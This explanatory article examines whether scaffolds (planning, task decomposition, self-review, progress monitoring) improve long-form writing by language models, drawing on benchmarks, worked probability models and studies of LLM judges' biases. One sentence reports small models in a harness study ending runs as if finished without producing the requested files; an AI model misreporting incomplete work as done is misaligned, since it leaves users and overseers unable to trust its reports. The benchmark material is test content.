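# Whether planning, task decomposition, self-review and progress monitoring improve writing by language models, and for which models

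## What writing scaffolds are and where the idea came from

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can write a long text from a single request, working from the first word to the last with no separate plan, check or revision. This is called single-pass generation. A developer can also surround the model with a scaffold, the prompts, steps and checks that guide the work without changing the model itself. A scaffold might ask for an outline, have the model write each chapter separately, count the words and send weak passages back for another attempt. A scaffold that calls the model several times, in a fixed or adaptive order, is a pipeline, and the model that does the work inside it is the backbone model. Scaffolds take extra time and computing, so it matters whether they improve writing, by how much, and whether strong models gain more or less from them than weak ones.

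### A diary with appointments

Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *LongGenbench*, asked models to write a diary for an invented person, with one entry for every week of the year. In one example, the diarist is a photographer named Sophia whose husband's birthday is on May 13. She attends a fashion week in Paris in weeks 24 and 25 and goes to a parenting workshop every four weeks. Each diary request contains five one-off events, one event that covers a range of weeks and one that recurs. According to Wan, Mu and colleagues (2025), who used the same test in *A Cognitive Writing Perspective for Constrained Long-Form Text Generation*, each entry must have at least 200 words, or at least 10,400 for the year. No single entry is hard, and a patient person with a calendar could write the whole diary.

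Many models left the text incomplete. Some wrote only the opening weeks, and others wrote only the weeks that had events in them. OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes produced a few sample entries instead of the full text, and it completed 67% of the required units across the benchmark's diaries, menus and building plans. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), about half the attempts at texts of up to 50 sections failed, and no model completed a text of more than 50. A model might stop after 10 of 40 sections with a polite closing line, or jump from an early section straight to the last. *LongWriter* (2024) had already reported that most earlier models could not meet requests for more than 2,000 words.

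Models also missed requirements in the entries they did write. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 63% on one-off events, 60% on ranges and only 17% on recurring events. *LongDPO* (2025) gives a typical example in which the diarist must visit the farmers' market every five weeks from week 10. The model included the market in week 10, but in week 15 it sent the family to a botanical garden instead.

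Models also drift as they write long texts. Wu and colleagues found that models followed the instructions less and less once the text passed about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). About 45% of the long outputs were heavily repetitive. One diary set in San Francisco still described warm weather in December.

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Much stronger models now exist, so the failure rates can't be used to estimate how often current systems fail, but they do show which problems the builders of scaffolds were trying to fix.

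### Why a single pass cannot go back

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it takes in everything so far, meaning the request plus its own output, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a selection rule picks one token, and the program adds that token to the end of the text. Then the cycle starts again. For a request $x$ and a text of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole text is

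$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each token's probability depends on the earlier tokens, and the procedure never changes those tokens. Suppose the model leaves the market visit out of the diary's week 15 entry. Once it reaches week 16, it can mention the visit late but cannot add it to the earlier entry.

Models also end a text by choosing a token, and the text stops as soon as the selection rule picks a special end token. If the model writes a closing sentence after ten entries, the end token becomes a likely next choice. Wu and colleagues suspect that training contributes to early endings, because the examples that teach models to follow instructions are typically under 200 tokens.

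The cause of drift is less certain. Models draw on the request through attention, which gives each earlier token a weight when the model scores the next one. He and colleagues tracked how much weight two small models gave the stated requirements while writing a 40-section diary. While the diary went well, the weight rose sharply at the start of each section. In the smaller model, it fell almost to zero after about 1,500 tokens, and the text became repetitive. In the larger model, it spiked abnormally just before the model skipped to the final section. He and colleagues treat this as a correlation and leave open other causes, such as the length of the training texts.

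The restriction applies only within one pass, though. A second call can take the finished draft as input and write a new version. A model with a thinking mode can also plan in private reasoning before it answers.

### The Flower and Hayes model of human writing

The idea that writing needs more than one pass is older than language models. In 1981 Linda Flower and John Hayes published a theory of how people write, based largely on recordings of writers thinking aloud as they composed. They described three processes. Planning covers setting goals, generating ideas and organising them. Translating turns those ideas into sentences. Reviewing means evaluating the text and revising it. A fourth component, the monitor, controls when the writer switches between processes. This can happen at any point, so a writer may stop in the middle of a sentence to change the plan, or reread a paragraph and discover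 a new goal. The processes also draw on the writer's long-term memory and on the task itself, which includes the text produced so far.

Wan and colleagues apply this account to language models. In their view, single-pass generation does the translating well but has no separate planning step, cannot revise earlier tokens, and does not check progress against the goals. The inability to revise follows directly from how models produce text. The other two claims are weaker, since a model could in principle do some planning or checking in its internal computation without writing any of it down. Early stopping and skipped weeks fit their diagnosis, but they would also fit a model trained on too few long texts.

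Thinking aloud captures only what writers are conscious of, and Flower and Hayes learned little from it about how people form sentences. Hayes later added working memory to their model, and *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* then removed the monitor, planning and reviewing as separate processes. Builders of scaffolds mostly still draw on the older version, which is a useful source of ideas about which steps to try but not evidence that those steps help a language model.

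### Does outlining help people?

There is experimental evidence from human writers on at least one of the steps. In *Writing Performance*, the psychologist Ronald Kellogg (1987) had college students write letters with or without a written outline, and with a rough or a polished first draft. The outline improved the letters but did not make the students more efficient overall. The kind of first draft made no difference to quality.

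In *Attentional Overload And Writing Performance*, Kellogg (1988) investigated why outlining helps. While people wrote, he measured how quickly they reacted to a second task, as a sign of mental effort, and had them report which part of the writing process they were engaged in. Judges again rated the documents higher when the writer had made an outline. In a second experiment, a mental outline helped as much as a written one, so the benefit did not come from using the paper as a memory aid. Both kinds of outline let writers spend more of their time turning ideas into sentences.

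The benefit of planning can depend on the kind of plan. Limpo and Alves (2018), in *Effects of planning strategies on writing dynamics and final texts*, randomly assigned 63 Portuguese undergraduates to three groups of 21 before they wrote an argumentative essay about student initiation rites. One group had ten minutes to fill in an outline with boxes for the premise, arguments, counter-arguments and conclusion. Another had the same time to list ideas on a blank sheet. The third did an unrelated memory test. Judges who did not know the purpose of the study scored the essays from 1 to 7. After adjustment for essay length and reaction speed, the averages were 4.57 for the structured outline, 3.83 for the list and 3.79 for no plan. The outline's advantage was moderate, about 0.6 standard deviations, but the sample was small and the outline group had spent more time on the topic than the group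 with no plan. Limpo and Alves also found little evidence for Kellogg's explanation that outlining helps by changing the pattern of work during writing.

The benefit of outlining also depends on what the task already supplies. Limpo and Alves describe a 1990 experiment in which Kellogg gave some students only a topic, others a topic and ideas, and others a suggested organisation as well. Outlining helped most when students had only the topic, less when they also had ideas, and not at all when they had the organisation too. The benefit depends on the writer as well. In a 2014 study by Baaijen, Galbraith and de Glopper, outlining improved the texts of some writers but had no added benefit for those who saw writing as a way of working out their own thoughts.

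The request for the diary already sets its organisation, which is 52 weeks in order. A plan for the diary is instead meant to turn "every five weeks from week 10" into weeks 10, 15, 20 and so on up to 50. The outlining experiments did not test this use of planning, and the essays in the 2018 study averaged a little over 400 words.

### Four functions of a scaffold

*TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "cognitive scaffolds" for the goals, outlines and sketches that guide a writer but do not appear in the final text. It describes an editor for people that stores this material in the upper branches of a document tree. Scaffolds for language models produce similar material automatically and mostly serve four functions.

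Planning means producing an outline or a list of goals before writing. For the diary, that could be a list of the 52 weeks with the events of each.

Task decomposition means splitting a long text into units that the model writes separately, for example with one call for each week the text covers. Flower and Hayes's account has no separate process for this, but its planning process includes breaking a large goal into smaller ones.

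In self-review, the model criticises its own draft and revises it without outside information. For example, it might reread the entry for week 15 and add the market.

Progress monitoring means comparing the text so far with its targets, such as word count or required content. The model can do this, or a few lines of ordinary code can, for example by flagging that week 31 is 40 words short. The name recalls Flower and Hayes's monitor, but the job is narrower because their monitor chooses the next process, while in many pipelines the developer has already fixed the order.

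The best-known methods combine these functions differently. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, and Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine in 2023. Wan and colleagues built the CogWriter pipeline for the diary task and related tasks.

| Method | What happens with the diary | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | The prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning, such as which events fall in which weeks, before the diary itself | Planning |
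| Self-Refine | The model writes the diary, criticises it and rewrites it | Self-review |
| Outline pipeline | One call writes a week-by-week outline, and later calls write the entries from it | Planning, task decomposition |
| Full pipeline, such as CogWriter | A planning call assigns events to weeks, separate calls write the entries, and checks on the plan and the word counts trigger revisions | All four |

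### Three meanings of "better"

A better diary could be one that meets the stated requirements, with the market in week 15 and all 52 weeks present. It could be one that reaches the requested length. He and colleagues score this by comparing the average length $\mu$ of several attempts with the target $L$:

$$\text{length accuracy} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \left|\frac{\mu - L}{L}\right|\right) \times 100.$$

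Or it could be a diary that someone would want to read. Literary or professional quality is the hardest of these to measure, and researchers often leave it to an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark, which checks whether models follow instructions, may not fully capture creativity.

A model can get the highest quality score while falling far short of the requested length. In a test by He and colleagues, models were asked for texts of 100 sections with a target of 20,000 words. DeepSeek-R1 received the highest quality score, 93.3%, but its texts averaged 1,198 words, about 6% of the target. LongWriter-8B, which its developers trained specially for long outputs, wrote the most, 6,320 words on average, and had the lowest quality score, 66.7%.

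A scaffold can therefore help with one goal and not another. Asking for 200 words in each of 52 separate calls largely solves the problem of length, and a plan that puts "farmers' market" into the prompt for week 15 makes that requirement hard to miss. Neither step makes the life the model invents for Sophia more interesting. Separate calls may even make the diary worse to read, because entries written without the others in the prompt can repeat their anecdotes or contradict them. Self-review targets quality more directly, but it can help only if the model can tell a better draft from a worse one.

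### Capability and elicitation

Deciding which models gain from scaffolds requires a measure of each model's capability. One measure is the model's single-pass score on the same task, and another is its size and release date. The two often agree, but not on the tests by Wu and colleagues. GPT-4o mini completed 97% of the required units, while the larger GPT-4o completed 67%. On the longer version of the tasks, the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) completed 78%, and the one with 70 billion completed 63%. If a scaffold helped the larger models most, the result would suggest that it favors strong models when strength is judged by size, but weak models when strength is judged by single-pass completion.

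A single-pass result such as GPT-4o's low score can also understate a model's ability, because a model that writes only a few sample entries may still be able to write all 52. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, and inference-time elicitation does this with prompts and scaffolds instead of training. In a related experiment, He and colleagues intervened at a lower level, in the choice of tokens. They left Qwen2.5-7B unchanged, blocked the end token until the last section had begun, and raised the score of the next section's title once the current section was long enough. On the 100-section task, the average output rose from 445 words to 15,651, and the quality score stayed at 86.7%. The model could already write at that length but had been stopping early.

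A program that counts words is a different kind of help because it gives the model a count that the model may be unable to work out reliably, whatever the prompt.

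## Theoretical reasons why gains could rise or fall with capability

Most steps in a writing scaffold, unlike a word counter, depend on the model itself, which has to write the plan, follow it and judge its own draft. A model that does these things badly may gain nothing from the scaffold or write worse with it, so gains could rise with capability. Gains could also fall with capability, because a stronger model may already plan without being prompted and makes fewer mistakes for the scaffold to fix.

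Research outside prose supports both arguments. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested five harnesses (scaffolds around models that use tools) on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Of 357 usable runs, 127 produced none of the files the task asked for, and 85 of these ended normally, as if the work were complete. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), letting models correct their own logic programs in a loop raised average success from 54.6% to 78.0%, but the stronger reasoning models used the loop more effectively. DeepSeek V3 needed more than five revisions on average, and over a third of the programs it approved were wrong.

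*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) argues from coding experiments that gains fall as capability rises, which it calls the "compensation view". On this view, a scaffold supplies the working habits that a task requires and the model lacks, so it has less to add to a capable model, which already has many of them.

### A worked model of planning

Some simple arithmetic shows how both arguments can hold at different levels of capability. The numbers here are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that the score is the share of a text's requirements that the model meets. With a planning scaffold, the model first writes a plan, which is valid with probability $q$. It meets a share $r$ of the requirements when it works from a valid plan and a share $b$ when it does not have one. In a single pass it meets a share $s$. The scaffold therefore changes the score by

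$$\Delta_{\text{plan}} = q\,r + (1-q)\,b - s.$$

| Model | $q$ | $r$ | $b$ | Score with scaffold | Single-pass score $s$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.45 | +0.27 |
| Strong | 1.00 | 0.97 | any | 0.97 | 0.95 | +0.02 |

Planning hurts the weak model because most of its plans are faulty. In the diary task, a faulty plan might put the five-weekly market visit in weeks 10, 16 and 22, and a model that followed it would write the visit into the wrong entries. Llama-3.1-8B is a real small model that failed at the planning step. With these numbers, the weak model would break even if half its plans were valid, since $q = (s-b)/(r-b) = 0.25/0.50$. If a stronger model wrote its plans and they were always valid ($q = 1$), the loss of 0.10 would become a gain of 0.25.

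The loss occurs only if a faulty plan is worse than no plan ($b < s$). If a faulty plan did no harm, $b$ would equal $s$ and the change would be $q(r-s)$, which is never negative as long as valid plans help. The weak model would then gain 0.075. A developer can get close to this by having a program check the plan and return to single-pass generation if it fails the check.

The strong model's gain is limited instead by a ceiling effect. It already meets 95% of the requirements, so no scaffold can add more than 0.05. The scaffold removes about half of the middle model's failures and 40% of the strong model's, so their gains differ less when measured as the share of failures removed. On a harder task, such as a diary with many more recurring events, the strong model's single-pass score might fall to 0.45 and its gain might look like the middle model's. The model of planning predicts that gains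 peak at middling capability relative to the task, not at a particular model size.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) found this pattern in DeepSeek models on software tasks. Compared with a lightweight scaffold, the more elaborate OpenCode brought little improvement for DeepSeek-R1 and larger gains for DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two scaffolds scored almost the same, 34.3 and 33.7. The paper's explanation also relies on a threshold, with very weak models unable to use a complex scaffold reliably and strong ones able to solve many of the problems without it. The study's Qwen results were a less clear test of this explanation, so it remains a plausible reading of one model family's results.

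### How far ahead models already plan

The strong model's high single-pass score depends on the assumption that it can organize a text without writing a plan down. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for this kind of hidden planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word both caused the model to write that word and shaped the words before it.

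In one test, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely answer is "accountant", so the correct next word is "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the internal features that represented the planned word, models got fewer of these cases right, which suggests that the features influenced the choice.

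Longer planning was rare. In rhyming couplets, the larger models carried the required sound forward from the first line but showed little sign of building the second line towards a particular rhyme. A few internal features seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also used couplets, and tested how much information about the coming rhyme was present at the line break. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had a clear signal of the rhyme at that point. Gemma-3 models of every size had one, and it was stronger in the larger models.

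Hidden planning therefore seems to increase with scale, which is a reason to expect gains to fall, but these experiments cover only a few words or a single line, while a diary plan covers 52 entries. Much larger models are now in use, and some can plan in a thinking mode, so a strong model may not need a planning scaffold even if it cannot hold a whole diary plan in its internal state.

### False first steps

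A model may also plan worse while it writes than its ability allows. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, explain this with Bayes' rule. They treat the model as choosing among whole responses $z$ to a request $I$:

$$P(z \mid I) \propto P(I \mid z)\,P(z).$$

$P(z)$ is the model's prior, which reflects typical responses in that domain. $P(I \mid z)$ measures how well the request fits a particular response. Yan and colleagues argue that requests written by people differ subtly from the language a model has internalized. Many responses then seem to fit, so the prior has more influence and the opening follows a typical response instead of the one the request calls for. As the model adds its own words to the context, the fit becomes clearer and the plan shifts towards the request. Early plans therefore predict the later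 text poorly, and planning becomes more stable as the text grows.

Yan and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In the first experiment, each model guessed the heights of 60 random British adults in a row, in 69 runs with different starting heights. The researchers then tried to predict later guesses from the model's internal state. Their predictions were much less accurate for guesses further ahead. But predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, until the internal state accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

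The second experiment had a known right answer. The models continued a list of 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve with an average between −50 and 50. Then they continued a list that contained only their own numbers. When the true average was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9 after the outside list and 9.4 after its own. Later numbers moved close to the true average in both models. But continuing their own numbers did not always help. When the true average was 30, Llama's first new number averaged 29.4 after the outside list and 33.7 after its own. Qwen's starting points did not differ significantly between the two lists at any true average.

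The results of the height experiment have another possible explanation. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a program that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 would be easy to predict many steps ahead without planning. The models in the height task always picked the most likely token, which could have made their lists repetitive and easier to predict as they went on. Yan and colleagues also leave open whether the same pattern appears in free text.

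If it does, a written plan could help even a model that can already plan, because the model's own words would be in the context before it began the text itself. A rewrite would start from a complete draft. Yan and colleagues suggest that weak early planning may be why iterative refinement often helps. Their account does not predict how the gain changes with capability, and they tested only two models of similar size.

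### A worked model of self-review

Self-review can repair mistakes and can also introduce them. Let $e$ be the share of requirements that the draft misses. The model detects a share $d$ of these misses and successfully repairs a share $c$ of those it detects. It also raises a false alarm about a share $f$ of the requirements that the draft already meets, and a share $h$ of the resulting edits break the requirement. The net change is

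$$\Delta_{\text{review}} = e\,d\,c - (1-e)\,f\,h.$$

Suppose, again only for illustration, that $d = 0.5$, $c = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$ and $h = 0.5$. A draft that misses 40% of its requirements gains $0.16 - 0.03 = 0.13$. A draft that misses 5% gains 0.02 from repairs and loses almost 0.05 to false alarms, a net loss of about 0.03. The reviewer is equally good in both cases. The better draft simply has fewer mistakes to repair and more correct work to damage. The break-even error rate is

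$$e^* = \frac{fh}{dc + fh} = \frac{0.05}{0.45} \approx 11\%.$$

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same equation for question answering, with $dc$ as a single recovery rate and $fh$ as a single harm rate, and calls the result a base-rate effect. Llama-3.1-70B comes close to the illustrative values on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage. It corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 5.4% of its right ones wrong, so the break-even error rate is about 13%. Its first answers were wrong only 11% of the time, and review lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points. The equation holds for any measured rates, so this example illustrates the effect but does not test it. A test needs rates that carry over from one round, task or model to another.

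Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested whether both rates stay constant from round to round. If they do, repeated review pushes accuracy to the same limit, $1-e^*$, from any starting point. With the illustrative numbers, a model that starts at 60% rises towards 89%, and one that starts at 95% falls towards 89%. When Yang and colleagues varied the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B from 0% to 100%, its final accuracy was about the same each time. They also tested an ideal checker that never lets the model spoil a correct answer, which raises the limit to 100%. A program that counts words can come close to this ideal for length, since it never flags a 200-word entry as too short.

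The prediction that strong models lose from self-review depends mainly on false alarms staying constant as models improve. If false alarms fell below about 4% in the example, the model with a 5% error rate would gain. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed evidence from 2024 models. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, Llama3-8B changed 7.2% of its correct answers to wrong ones, while the 70B version changed only 3.6%. The two DeepSeek models showed a similar fall. On BoolQ, however, the larger DeepSeek model changed 10.1% and the smaller one 1.2%.

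Review also had opposite effects on two models that both started with high scores. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 93.6% to 92.1% after review, while Llama3-70B's rose from 90.7% to 92.7%. Llama3-70B corrected 48% of its wrong answers, twice the rate of GPT-4 Turbo.

The other assumptions also matter:

- Detection and false alarms may not be independent. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to reconsider its answers more critically, it corrected 49% of its wrong answers on average instead of 29%, but it spoiled 32% of its right ones instead of 9%.
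- Detection may not rise with capability. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as DeepSeek, the stronger model in that comparison. It suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors that are harder to fix, but this is a hypothesis, and the results on logic programs above show stronger models verifying better.
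- Repair may be much easier than detection. In *RefineBench* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each improved by about 44% when they received the list of criteria to meet, without any instructions on how to meet them.
- A repair may also break a different requirement, and the equation leaves this out. Adding the market to week 15 could push another event out of the entry.

Literary quality fits the equation poorly because a dull paragraph is not simply right or wrong. A false alarm might lead the model to replace a good sentence with a blander one. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) argues that a request to revise supplies no new information, so the model mostly generates another answer. It found that revision flattened the distribution of answers on subjective tasks. This could worsen the work of a model that writes well, even if its draft broke no explicit requirement.

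### What a scaffold can compute

A scaffold can also carry out a computation that the model inside it cannot do in one pass. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* for the problem of deciding whether a network of $N$ points joined by one-way links contains a route from a start point to a target.

In their scaffold, the model only answers questions of the form "is there a link from this point to that one?", which amounts to looking up one entry in a table. Ordinary code uses the answers to find the points the start links to, then the points those link to, and so on, while keeping a list of the points visited. This finds the correct answer with at most $N^2$ questions and memory proportional to $N$.

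Without the scaffold, the model must answer from the whole network at once. Gai and colleagues rely on earlier results about transformers, the usual architecture of language models. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, circuits in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers. These circuits also have a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Route finding is among the hardest problems in $\mathsf{NL}$, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory. If $\mathsf{NL}$ is not contained in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, as researchers widely believe, no such transformer of polynomial size can solve every case of route finding.

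The theorem also covers models that write a short chain of reasoning before answering. If the reasoning has about $c\log_2 n$ symbols for an input of length $n$, and each symbol comes from an alphabet of size $k$, there are only about $n^{c\log_2 k}$ possible chains. A shallow circuit can check this polynomial number of chains in parallel, so the reasoning adds no power in this sense. The proof does not extend to much longer reasoning because the number of chains grows too fast.

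Gai and colleagues also found evidence that the gain from a given scaffold can fall as the model grows or reasons for longer. They trained models to reproduce the work of a scaffolded model in one pass. On bracket-matching and box-pushing puzzles, models of the same size scored below the scaffolded one, and larger models narrowed or closed the gap. On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model matched its own scaffolded score once it had learned to write out at least 19 of the steps. On competition mathematics, a tree of 85 calls to Qwen3-1.7B reached 43.6%, while a single-pass model of the same size trained this way reached only about 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

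These results apply to prose only by analogy. The theorem is about solving every case for inputs of unlimited size, whereas a diary has 52 weeks and a reader can forgive a small mistake. The scaffold also needs correct answers to its small questions, and in prose there may be no exact answer to "does this chapter follow from the last?" A thinking mode can produce far more reasoning than the theorem allows. The closest match in writing might be a detective novel, where the author must trace what each character knew at each point through many small steps, a much harder computation than working out every fifth week of a year.

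A separate theory of task decomposition does address length. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) considers models that read long inputs and identifies three sources of error: the model's own mistakes, which can grow faster than the length of the input; the loss of dependencies between pieces when the input is split; and mistakes in merging the results. If the model's own mistakes grew with the square of the length, splitting a job into four equal parts would cut their total to a quarter. The same reasoning suggests that, in writing, models that handle length badly gain most from splitting. A model that stays accurate over a long text would gain little and would still risk inconsistencies between calls.

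### Predictions that experiments can test

The way a study measures gains can create a false trend. Wang and Huang found that gains appeared to rise with model size because no small model could use one scaffold, to fall because scores had a ceiling, and to peak because one model came from a different family. They concluded that they could not determine the direction of the trend from four model sizes. The size of the difference between models' gains also depends on whether gains are counted in points or as the share of failures removed. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over long inputs, the best scaffold for each model raised Qwen3.8-27B from 0% to 38.5% and GPT-5.6-sol from 60% to 68%. The gains are 38.5 and 8 points, but the scaffolds removed 38.5% of Qwen's failures and 20% of GPT's. Studies of writing should therefore report the single-pass score along with the gain.

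If this account of planning is right, planning scaffolds should help most when single-pass scores are middling, and a weak model whose own plans lower its scores should improve when a stronger model writes the plans. If its scores still fall, the weak model has trouble following plans rather than writing them. If a strong model gains little because its scores are already near the ceiling, it should gain more on harder tasks. If its gain stays near zero even as its single-pass score falls, a ceiling does not explain the small gain.

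Self-review should help less as drafts improve, and below some error rate it should make them worse, unless stronger models also mistake fewer correct passages for errors. Experiments can test this by counting the correct passages that revision spoils. Exact checks by a program should cause much less of this damage, so they should remain useful for strong models as long as those models still sometimes fail the checks.

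Longer reasoning should replace part of what a planning scaffold provides. A model should therefore gain less from an added outline with its thinking mode on than with it off, and this difference should be largest on tasks with many linked requirements.

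## How the writing is scored and how far the scores can be trusted

Testing these predictions requires a score for each text, usually a count of the requirements it meets or a verdict from an LLM judge.

### Counting requirements in LongGenBench

The diary is one of four scenarios in LongGenBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. The others are a year of restaurant menus, a skyscraper described floor by floor and a city described block by block. The short version of each requires about 16,000 tokens (52 weeks, 100 floors or 100 blocks). The long version requires about 32,000, for example with daily instead of weekly diary entries. Another benchmark with the same name has models answer many separate questions in one response, so its results are not comparable.

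Wu and colleagues classify the diary's events as single (one-off), range or periodic (recurring) instructions. The other scenarios have the same three kinds, at random positions. In the skyscraper, for example, the 34th floor might need an aerial gym, floors 1 to 9 a shopping mall, and every tenth floor starting from the 20th a small garden.

To score a text, a program splits it into units and picks out those that the instructions mention. The model Llama 3.3 70B then answers a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether the description of floor 11 includes a small art gallery. Its answers matched human labels in all 300 cases that Wu and colleagues checked.

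The results go into three measures:

$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{\text{units written}}{\text{units requested}}$$

$$\text{STIC-1} = \frac{\text{checks passed}}{\text{checks that fall in the units written}}, \qquad \text{STIC-2} = \frac{\text{checks passed}}{\text{all checks}}$$

STIC stands for "specific task instruction completion". Wu and colleagues score a small example by hand. A building must have three floors, with a coffee shop and a reception desk on floor 1 and a washroom on every floor, which makes five checks. The model describes floor 1 with a coffee shop and a washroom, describes floor 2 with a washroom, and stops. The completion rate is 2/3 because the model wrote two of the three floors. STIC-1 is 3/4 because the text passes three of the four checks for those two floors. STIC-2 is 3/5 because it counts all five checks, including the missing washroom on floor 3.

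The overall score is the completion rate times STIC-2, here 0.40. The missing floor lowers both numbers. If the model had added a third floor with no washroom, STIC-2 would still be 3/5, but the overall score would be 0.60.

A model can score higher on STIC-1 by stopping early. On the long version, Phi-3.5-8x7B wrote only 7.4% of the units and had the highest STIC-1 of any model, 62.9%, but its STIC-2 was 6.0%. A scaffold that gets a model to finish could therefore lower its STIC-1 even if the text is much better.

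The score also depends on how checks are counted. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a range or periodic requirement as met only if the fact appears in every one of its units, but in the three-floor example each washroom counts separately. Counted that way, Sophia's diary has about 20 checks, and 13 of them concern the parenting workshop every four weeks, so one instruction accounts for most of the score. The program also checks only the units where a fact belongs, so a diary in which Sophia went to the workshop every week would pass all 13 checks.

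### Three benchmarks with broader tasks

LongBench-Write, which comes from *LongWriter*, has 120 requests in English and Chinese, each with a word count. For a requested length $l$ and an actual length $l'$, the length score is

$$S_l = \begin{cases} 100\cdot\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{l'}{l}-1\right)\right) & \text{if } l' > l,\\[4pt] 100\cdot\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{l}{l'}-1\right)\right) & \text{if } l' \le l. \end{cases}$$

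If the request is for 1,000 words, a text of 2,000 words scores 67 for length and a text of 500 words scores 50. GPT-4o rates quality on six dimensions, such as coherence and depth, and is told to ignore length. The final score is the average of the length and quality scores, so a pipeline that raised the length score from 50 to 90 would gain 20 points overall even if the quality score stayed the same.

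*HelloBench* (Que, Duan and colleagues, 2024) contains 647 tasks, including open questions, summaries and stories to continue. Each type of task has a checklist of four to six questions about the response. People answered the checklists and gave overall scores, and a linear regression on their answers set the weight of each question. GPT-4o then fills in the checklist for each new text. The published scores are rescaled so that zero marks an acceptable text and 100 a perfect one. Texts written by GPT-4o averaged 48.55, the best in the comparison, which corresponds to about 87% of the available checklist points.

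*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind LongGenBench) covers the widest range of writing, with 1,239 requests in 100 subdomains from legal opinions to advertising. A language model writes five criteria for each request, and a judge, usually a small critic model trained for this purpose, scores the text from 1 to 10 on each criterion. The paper gives the critic's input limit as 2,048 tokens, although the tested models may write up to 16,000. If the limit includes the text, the critic receives only part of a long one. Wu, Mei and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is imprecise for complex length requirements, such as word counts for each section. Progress monitoring is meant to help with requirements like these.

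### How a language model judges a text

An LLM judge receives a prompt with the original request, the text and instructions about what to look for. It usually writes a short explanation before its verdict. The verdict can be a score for one text, a choice between two texts or a ranking of several. Researchers may add to the prompt a rubric, which lists the criteria, or a reference answer.

Some judges favor a text because of where it appears in the prompt. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, gave judges pairs of creative texts in both orders and counted how often a judge picked the same position both times, and so preferred a different text each time. GPT-4o mini did this for 78.7% of the pairs, GPT-5.2 for 46.0% and Kimi-K2.6 for 10.6%. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the advantage of position,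 but it doesn't reveal which text in these pairs is better.

Length is harder to correct for because people often prefer longer texts too. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users write stories from prompts and vote for the ones they like. The more popular story was longer in 65% of the pairs. A judge trained on these pairs learned to pick the longer story in most cases. Fein and colleagues therefore removed pairs until the more popular story was shorter as often as it was longer.

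Judges can also give high scores to text that is tidy and wide-ranging but not useful. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly on general software syntax, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes earlier research in which judges scored leniently and often failed to detect that researchers had deliberately damaged a text's facts or coherence.

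A judge may also favor text from its own model. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, who popularized LLM judges in 2023, called this self-enhancement bias, but their data were too limited to establish it. A judge from the same family as the writer may also miss the same errors. For example, a model that misses a contradiction between two diary entries while writing them may miss it again while grading them.

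### How often judges agree with people

LitBench is the largest of these tests for fiction. It has 2,480 test pairs of stories averaging about 550 words, and the votes for the two stories in a pair differ by at least 25%. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Small open models scored 56% to 60%. Fein and colleagues then trained judges on 43,827 other pairs, and the best reached 78%.

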